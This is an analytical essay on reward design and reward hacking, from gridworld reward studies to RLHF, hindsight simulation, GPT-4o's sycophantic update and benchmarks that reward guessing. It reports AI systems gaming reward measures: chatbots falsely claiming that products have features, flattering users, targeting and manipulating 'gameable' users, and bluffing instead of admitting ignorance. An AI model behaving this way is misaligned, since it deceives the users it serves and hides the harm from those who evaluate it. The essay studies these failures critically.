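Booth and colleagues first trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between the rankings for two learning rates, which control how much the agent changes after each experience. With one reward function, agents spent an average of at most about 20,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger when the discount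 factor was 0.99, but at least 87,000 when it was 0.8.

They call a reward function *overfitted* if it beats an alternative under the algorithm and settings the designer tried, but does worse across a wider range. The 0.11 for learning rates is cleaner evidence of overfitting than the comparison of discount factors, because a different γ can change which behaviour earns the most, as in the water example. A different learning rate leaves the best behaviour the same and affects only how the agent learns it. Many of the 5,196 functions were combinations that no engineer would write, but the results were similar for 107 functions that people had written by hand. Across pairs of four algorithms, the correlations for these ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

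### What thirty practitioners wrote

In the second part of the study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning had an hour to train an agent for Hungry-Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They chose the reward function, algorithm and settings, watched the agent's results, and revised their choices as often as they liked. They explained their thinking aloud as they worked. Everyone received $40, and the ten whose submissions performed best earned another $10.

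Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each participant's reward function and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the true goal. This test does not depend on how well a particular agent learned. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the reward functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 percent did. The researchers shrank the grid after seeing the first 12 participants struggle, but 8 of the 18 who used the smaller grid still failed.

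The recordings suggest why. When choosing rewards, 83 percent of participants talked about how good the states were relative to each other, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might visit some states more often. One participant gave the highest reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest for being both, which seems sensible. But because the same participant gave 0.3 for being hungry and not thirsty, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink for the rest of the episode.

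Another participant warned that such an agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", yet submitted a reward of 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty. That worked when the food was close, but when it was far away, the agent earned more reward by staying by the water. Participants trained each new agent on a randomly chosen layout, so this participant may have seen mostly easy layouts and concluded that the problem had gone away.

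Almost all participants (97 percent) rewarded something other than the true goal, although every available algorithm could learn from the true goal alone. In the researchers' own tests, the plain reward for not being hungry was the best of the 107 handwritten functions for two of the four algorithms. Shaping is often necessary in harder tasks, so these participants may have been following a habit that works well there.

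The figure for overfitting is less reliable than the figure for failed reward functions. Of 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, the researchers counted 15 (68 percent) as having overfitted. They counted a participant if any function she had rejected beat her final choice by 20,000 steps under at least one of three standard algorithms. That gap is only 2 percent of the million training steps, and each participant had several chances to be counted. When the researchers instead compared averages over all three algorithms, the share fell to 46 percent.

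This study comes closer than the field cases to showing neglect by someone who sets a rule for others. The agent's response was foreseeable, because participants knew the rules of the task and could have added up the rewards. Their comments show what they considered when choosing the numbers, and they had no obvious reason to want an agent that failed. But they had only an hour, and some of their mistakes may reflect too little testing rather than faulty reasoning. We also can't know from this study how many would have chosen differently after a lesson on how rewards add up, because none of them received one.

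### Comparing whole sequences instead of states

The designer in the ten-step example could have found her mistake by comparing totals. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this idea into a measure called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. Someone who knows the task well compares pairs of trajectories and says which one in each pair is better. A computer then adds up the rewards in each trajectory and checks whether the totals agree with that person's judgements. The coefficient is Kendall's tau with a correction for ties:

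(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function treats as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person treats as equal.

In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked, and −50 for a crash. A reckless policy that arrives safely 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the reward function orders five of them as most people would, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. As in the example with the water, the designer has ranked the simple outcomes correctly but set the wrong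 differences between their rewards.

In their study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. Booth's participants had written some of these functions. Each practitioner made choices both with and without the coefficient.

| Information | Chose the better reward function | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
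| With the coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, about half of the participants did no better than chance. They also took longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. The test favoured the coefficient because the researchers had ranked the trajectories by the true goal, so participants who had the coefficient only needed to pick the function with the higher score.

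Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. The resulting agents landed on the target in 63 percent of attempts with the coefficient and 20 percent without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the group without the coefficient had five members. That group's average and standard error were both 0.20, which implies that one member's reward function worked almost every time and the other four's hardly ever did, so one more member's success could have changed the conclusion.

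The coefficient gave one group in this study a single number to improve. Nobody learned from it that rewards add up, since both groups could see the total reward for every trajectory. The group with the coefficient still needed 44 rounds of adjustment on average, compared with 50 in the other group. The researchers later developed a method that learns the reward function automatically from the expert's preferences.

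The coefficient can reveal only mistakes that affect the trajectories on the list. If no trajectory shows an agent standing at the water all day, a reward function that favours this behaviour can still score 1. The researchers in the 2025 study therefore took trajectories from agents they had partly trained with different reward functions, which produced more varied behaviour than a designer might think of herself. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a way to prevent the mistake earlier. Its method guides the designer through a list of the outcomes she cares about and builds the reward from those, instead of from intermediate behaviour that seems helpful.

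### Language models that write and revise rewards

Since about 2023, researchers have handed much of this work to language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing such methods. Most of them repeat the same loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
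2. The system checks that the programs run. Some methods also test whether a reward function ranks successful attempts above failed ones, much as the alignment coefficient does.
3. The system trains a policy with each remaining reward function.
4. It measures how well each policy performs, using either the benchmark's own score or the opinion of a second model that looks at images of the behaviour.
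5. It keeps the best reward function and returns the results to the language model, which writes a new set.

For a task in which a robot arm presses a button, the language model wrote eight reward functions in one round. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. An engineer who wrote only one of the eight could have ended up with either policy.

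The researchers implemented 14 published methods and compared six of them on up to 21 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions, and most methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve did best overall, but the other methods performed similarly to each other.

To find out what makes a method work, the researchers tested 30 design choices on nine tasks. They switched on one choice at a time in up to three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

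- giving the language model the last four turns of its conversation;
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward function, instead of the final version;
- summarising the feedback;
- ranking reward functions by whether the policy completed the task.

Many choices that had seemed promising, including several of the researchers' own ideas, made no clear difference. With 30 comparisons, one of the four successes could easily be due to chance. But the researchers built two new methods from a few simple choices, and these ranked first and second overall, even when the tasks used to develop them were excluded. The designers of these automated methods thus seem to have had trouble predicting which features would help, as Booth's participants did with rewards.

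Repeating the loop did not bring the reward functions closer to the *reference reward* that people had written for each environment. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. This is not necessarily a failure. Different reward functions can produce equally good behaviour, so we have to judge these methods by what the trained policies do.

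### Nine policies that did not really walk

Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated, on five-point scales, whether the policy had completed the task and whether it had done so in the way they would expect. The correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 on the simpler robot-arm tasks, but only 0.26 on two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl.

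The clips included 67 walking or crawling policies, nine of which earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine, some of which flailed frantically, to be unnatural. To check whether this was just an artifact of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward.

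Two raters are enough to show that this reference reward has a loophole, because it takes only a few clear examples, and anyone who watches a robot rock in place can see that it is not walking. The simulator calculated the rewards, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion. The raters were also confident about these tasks, and they gave the lowest possible score in 70 of their 73 ratings for naturalness.

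We can't estimate from their ratings how often high-scoring policies behave badly, because the researchers picked clips to cover a range of scores and all nine policies came from two tasks. Even if a quarter of all high-scoring policies walked naturally, a random sample of nine would contain no natural walker about one time in 13. Two people also can't represent what the public would call natural, especially when both worked on the study and knew its purpose, though they didn't know which method had produced each clip. Across all the tasks, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, and the second figure comes from 17 clips that both had rated. The study therefore gives little basis for ranking methods by how natural their results look.

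Unnatural movement can also be dangerous. In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The raters were unlikely to notice this because video does not show force. A model that judges from images has the same problem. The model in this study was also least accurate for the best policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

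The people who wrote the reference rewards may have known that the walking reward would allow odd gaits and considered it good enough for comparing algorithms, so these bad outcomes don't show that they neglected anything. Allowing odd gaits becomes a bigger problem when an automated search uses the same reward to choose between reward functions. With such a search, no one needs to predict how a policy will respond to a reward, because the search trains the policy and measures the result, but someone still has to foresee which bad results the measurement would miss.

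## Training AI on feedback given before the outcome is known

Engineers can write a reward function for a robot arm, but nobody knows how to write one for good advice. Developers of language models therefore ask people to rate the model's answers, and train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters usually judge the advice at the end of a conversation, before anyone has acted on it, so the rater's limited foresight now affects training as well as the designer's.

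### From ratings to rewards

RLHF usually starts with a model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, divide the rest of the process into three steps:

1. People compare two answers or conversations and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. With equal scores the chance is 50 percent, and with a lead of 2 points it is about 88 percent.
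3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, the algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

In this formula, x is the request, y is the answer, and r is the reward model's score. The new model gives that answer probability π, and the original model gives it probability π₀. The second term penalizes the new model for moving away from the original, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the model can move but not in which direction.

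A common algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Neither method uses information about what happened after the rating.

### A forecast that the answer can influence

A user who rates a joke already knows whether it was funny, but to rate advice about a television, she has to predict how well the television will suit her. She bases this prediction partly on what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic. Unlike the players in Jehiel's limited-horizon model, she may think carefully about the eventual outcome, but her forecast depends partly on the system she is rating.

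Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two values. Let *z* be the user's state of mind after the conversation, *s* a possible state of the world, and U(s, z) the benefit she can expect in that state, given what she will do. In simplified notation, the *foresight value* is

Σ b(s|z)·U(s, z)

where b(s|z) is how likely she thinks each state is. The *hindsight value* is

Σ P(s)·U(s, z)

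where P(s) comes from a *world model*, a system that predicts outcomes without seeing the conversation. Her state of mind affects both values because it determines what she buys. Only in the foresight value does it also determine how good the purchase appears to be.

In their experiments, Liang and colleagues scored how well a user's choice actually turned out. A purchase that fails the user's requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs 400 and the user pays 500 for another suitable one, the score is 400/500 = 0.8.

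Suppose the customer needs 8K resolution and none of the televisions in the shop has it. If the chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing and scores 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K and she is 95 percent sure of it, she expects a score of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. She leaves a good rating and takes home a television that scores −1. A rater who compares the two answers before the television is used will probably prefer the false one, and training will make such answers more common even though no one at the company wanted them.

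### Advice on televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, a user chose one of three options or none. Every option had a price and eight features, such as a television's screen size, a restaurant's wine list or a course's certificate. The chatbot could see a table of these features, with some entries left unspecified. The user could sometimes see the prices but had to ask the chatbot about the features.

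The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users and the outcomes and rated the conversations. It supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

In the RLHF version, the simulated user rated the service immediately. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), she rated it after learning how her decision had turned out. With *partial hindsight*, she learned whether the product she had bought met her requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, she received the full information about the outcome.

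The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, so the average user would have been better off buying nothing. With partial hindsight, both rose, and with oracle hindsight they were closer together. Satisfaction stayed much lower than with immediate feedback, probably because a truthful chatbot sometimes has to disappoint people. For restaurants and courses, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

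*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined what the RLHF-trained chatbots told users about the cheapest product. When the table showed that this product lacked the feature the user wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that it had the feature in 11.8 percent of cases before RLHF and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the table left the feature unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate which claims the model treated as likely to be true. These estimates changed less than the model's statements to users did, so the training seems to have made those statements depend less on what the model treated as true, rather than confused it about the products. This study has the same lead authors as the first and looks more closely at the same models, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

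### Two hundred shoppers

The simulated users might not have behaved like people, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 Americans online. Each participant shopped for one product with a version of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants chose questions from a short menu, received answers the model had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service. Those who bought the product next learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

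| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings of the chatbots were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at them would have found no reason to choose the chatbot that helped people more. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings also had no reliable relationship with how well participants' purchases turned out.

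This is the strongest part of the study, because people, rather than a model, supplied the ratings. But the products were imaginary, the task took about five minutes, and the participants faced only ten different scenarios. The reported significance tests appear to treat every participant as independent, so they overstate how sure we can be that the results apply to other products.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the simulated rater agreed with people. For each of ten scenarios, 30 participants compared two chatbots, and the simulated rater's choice matched the majority's every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a rater that matched the majority only 74 percent of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 attempts. Using the majority vote also hides how much individual participants differed.

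### Effects outside the shop

A chatbot that learns to mislead shoppers may also become less reliable on other subjects. Liang and colleagues trained their models only on shopping, then gave them standard tests. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains invented information, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question-answering fell from 57 to 50 percent after RLHF, no better than guessing. After RLHS it was 58 percent. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. RLHS also did better than RLHF on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on TrustLLM's measures of flattery and privacy.

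Most of these differences are small, and the scores come without error margins. The TrustLLM score for summarizing text even rose slightly after RLHF. The tests are some evidence that training on shopping also affects other tasks, but this evidence is much weaker than the user study's evidence for effects on shopping itself.

### Why a poor simulator can still help

A simulated outcome can be useful to raters even though it may be wrong. In the example of the shop without any 8K televisions, suppose the simulator wrongly predicts in 20 percent of cases that the television will be suitable. The false claim then gets an average reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, while the honest answer still gets 0. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so a more confident claim can't change the 20 percent. The chatbot can still affect what the user buys, but it gains nothing by making her too optimistic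 about the purchase.

Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same model they were training. With PPO, true utility was 0.12 using the Llama-2-7B simulator, 0.18 using the large simulator, and −0.71 under immediate feedback.

The argument fails if the simulator's errors are large and consistent. In the example, if the simulator were wrong more than half the time, making the false claim would raise the chatbot's average rating. If it simulated every expensive television as having 8K, the chatbot would learn to recommend expensive televisions. The argument also fails if the simulator's input includes the conversation and it treats the chatbot's claims as true. Leaving the conversation out is easy when the outcome is an entry in a table, but harder when it depends on the details of the advice, as with a plan for treating an illness. Even with a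 perfect simulator, a charming chatbot may get a better rating for the same outcome because the rater remembers the conversation.

The simulation must also extend far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees only N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹·(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the total can never exceed 10. Ten steps of hindsight leave room for an error of 3.1, and thirty steps reduce it to 0.4. The proof covers only effects that arrive too late for the rater to see, not mistakes in the simulation.

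A rater with partial hindsight can also be unaware of a better option the user could have had. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $770 model had them, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only a $950 model. She bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so she had no reason to complain. Her true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, and a rater in her position could not have known that it could have been 1 with the cheaper model.

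### Missing facts or missing foresight

The shopping task mixes poor foresight with poor information. The user mispredicts what will happen after the conversation, which is why Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from that of a rater who cannot see everything the AI does. But she mispredicts it because she doesn't know a fact that is in the chatbot's table. A rater who could see the table would not need to simulate a purchase to discover the lie. Comparing RLHS with training on feedback from raters who had the table but no simulation would show how much hindsight itself contributes.

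A rater who trusts a false statement about a hidden feature isn't necessarily neglecting anything, because she could not have checked it and could hardly have foreseen the outcome. The developer, however, can work out in advance that ratings reward optimism. The researchers expected the harm and set out to measure it, so their experiments don't show what commercial developers predict.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to more capable models and less clear-cut advice. Whether a television has 8K is easy to check, but advice about a career or a marriage may take years to judge, and people may disagree about whether it was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simulating such long and complicated consequences may require adapting the simulation to each situation.

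### Other models trained to please an audience

An independent study found a much smaller effect of the same kind. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between two texts, and the researchers trained each model on the winner. In one of their two methods, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the texts for problems such as false product claims.

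The problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most started from a low level, which makes the relative increases look large. In the sales task, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by 14 percent, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, so training on approval does not always make a model less truthful. El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful, and a sales pitch can become more attractive without a false claim. In the shopping task, by contrast, a truthful chatbot often had to tell the user that the cheapest product was unsuitable.

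El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, and they preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing to human buyers, but no one received the product.

A more widely known result is now in doubt. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge computer programs or answers to questions about a text. It reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people that their output was correct, without making it correct more often. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute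 that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### Hearts from real users

The best evidence about real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on the heart symbols that users can attach to its answers. Users gave hearts to about 0.1 percent of answers. The researchers built a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

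| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye in every answer, even to a user who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

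Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they seemed to predict long-term satisfaction. Users whose share of answers with hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. But this link comes from a chatbot that had not yet been trained to earn hearts, and Goodhart's law gives us reason to doubt that the link would hold after that training. The live test counted hearts, so it does not establish whether users were better off or more likely to return.

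The goodbyes were foreseeable from the training data, but the researchers were not clearly negligent. They tried several weights, noticed the problem and judged 0.1 to be a better balance.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes a similar problem with the thumbs-up button. Users tended to press it at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so training a model to get more thumbs-ups could make it sycophantic. This happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Users also often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, which favoured long answers over useful questions. After an unsuccessful experiment, the developers stopped using these signals as a direct training reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

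By contrast, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that direct signals from users reduce reward hacking in a recommendation system. In a live test, training on these signals increased watch time by 0.610 percent, compared with 0.537 percent for training on a reward model's predictions. The two reports are compatible because they compare different things. Training on real reactions avoids the errors of a model that predicts them, but a user's reaction can still differ from what is in her interests. Unlike a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, watch time also records what a user did after receiving a recommendation.

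### When people rate too soon after acting

Feedback given after the user has acted can still come too early if the harm appears later. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In one task, users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, then made their decision and continued the conversation. Those who chose the harmful action had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings, so the chatbot learned to encourage the action and leave out its dangers. Hindsight simulation would have the same flaw if the simulation ended before the harm appeared. Rewarding outcomes can also give an AI system a reason to steer them, so some researchers prefer to reward each step according to an overseer's approval.

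Williams and colleagues call this task unrealistic, but another of their results relies on weaker assumptions. In therapy-like conversations, they made only some users "gameable", meaning these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving other users appropriate advice. A developer who checks average ratings or a small sample of conversations could easily miss this. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the behaviour only a little. Using other models to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

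*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Some effects may appear only after many such conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The study concludes that sycophantic AI made contact with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. A user who rates one conversation is unlikely to notice such an effect, and a simulator that predicts only whether she follows the advice would miss it too.

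## Reward changes with unintended effects in commercial AI models

Since 2025, several companies that sell AI models have published accounts of training rewards that had unwanted effects. Unlike most records of fines and targets, some of these accounts describe what the designer knew and expected before the decision. But the companies wrote them afterward, when hindsight can make a faint warning look clear, and chose which incidents and details to publish. The details that embarrass the company are therefore the most credible. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made such reports routine with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, but it still investigates its own models and writes its own reports.

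### A thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

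OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

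In a hypothetical example, the old rewards give a frank answer 4 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. An engineer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong, because the frank answer would still lead by 2.5 points. It would lead by 1 point after two changes, but after all three the flattering answer would lead by 0.5 points and training would make flattery more common.

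OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI also tested the combined update before releasing it. The model did well on the company's standard sets of questions, including those about behaviour. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to two versions, and seemed to like it.

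The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A good result was therefore weak evidence that users were better off, as in Meta's live test of hearts.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it now describes as "the wrong call".

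This comes close to meeting all three conditions for neglect. The response was foreseeable, because OpenAI had discussed the risk and its own guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI predicted a different response, since it expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance. It says it launched the model because of positive signals from users, and it withdrew the update within days. The third condition is the least certain. OpenAI benefits when people enjoy ChatGPT, so those who approved the launch may have welcomed a slightly more agreeable model and misjudged only how far it would go.

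OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had criticised that post as "relatively thin", but he compared the longer one of 2 May to a good report on a service outage. In it, OpenAI promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
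- let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give expert testers more say;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

These were plans, so they show what OpenAI thought had gone wrong but not whether it fixed the problem. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, and measuring it would reveal flattery only if people eventually tired of being flattered.

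### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A scoring rule can encourage false statements even when there is no user to please. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that *hallucinations*, a language model's plausible but false statements, persist partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer therefore scores no worse than "I don't know".

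If a model is 20 percent confident in its best guess, its expected score depends on the penalty for an error:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance, and it is strictly better if the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A model with confidence *p* then expects

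*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90 percent requires a penalty of 9. (For 75 percent the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth allowed partial credit, but its grading scale suggested that admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

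The scoring rule can change which model looks better. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores 2 points higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead. The comparison shows how little a leaderboard based on accuracy reveals about guessing, but it does not show that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many ways.

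Proving that guessing raises a model's expected score under these rules is easier than showing that the rules explain what commercial models do. Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under two scoring systems to test that explanation. They also trace many errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns from large amounts of text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong at that stage. Scoring can then explain only why later training fails to remove such errors.

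There are other explanations for hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) mentions a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, and evidence that human raters prefer answers they agree with. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. But in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. We would expect this if training rewarded bluffing, but it does not rule out the other causes.

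The designers here, who write benchmarks or train models to do well on them, could have foreseen the guessing. Several Indian and American exams have deducted marks for wrong answers, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* already counted wrong answers separately from questions a model did not attempt. Little is known about what the designers predicted. Someone who writes a benchmark to measure ability may never have thought of it as an incentive.

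The third condition is doubtful, because even a developer who understands the problem may keep rewarding guesses. A company that trained its model to be cautious would fall in the rankings while its competitors' models kept guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change, and doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination would be enough.

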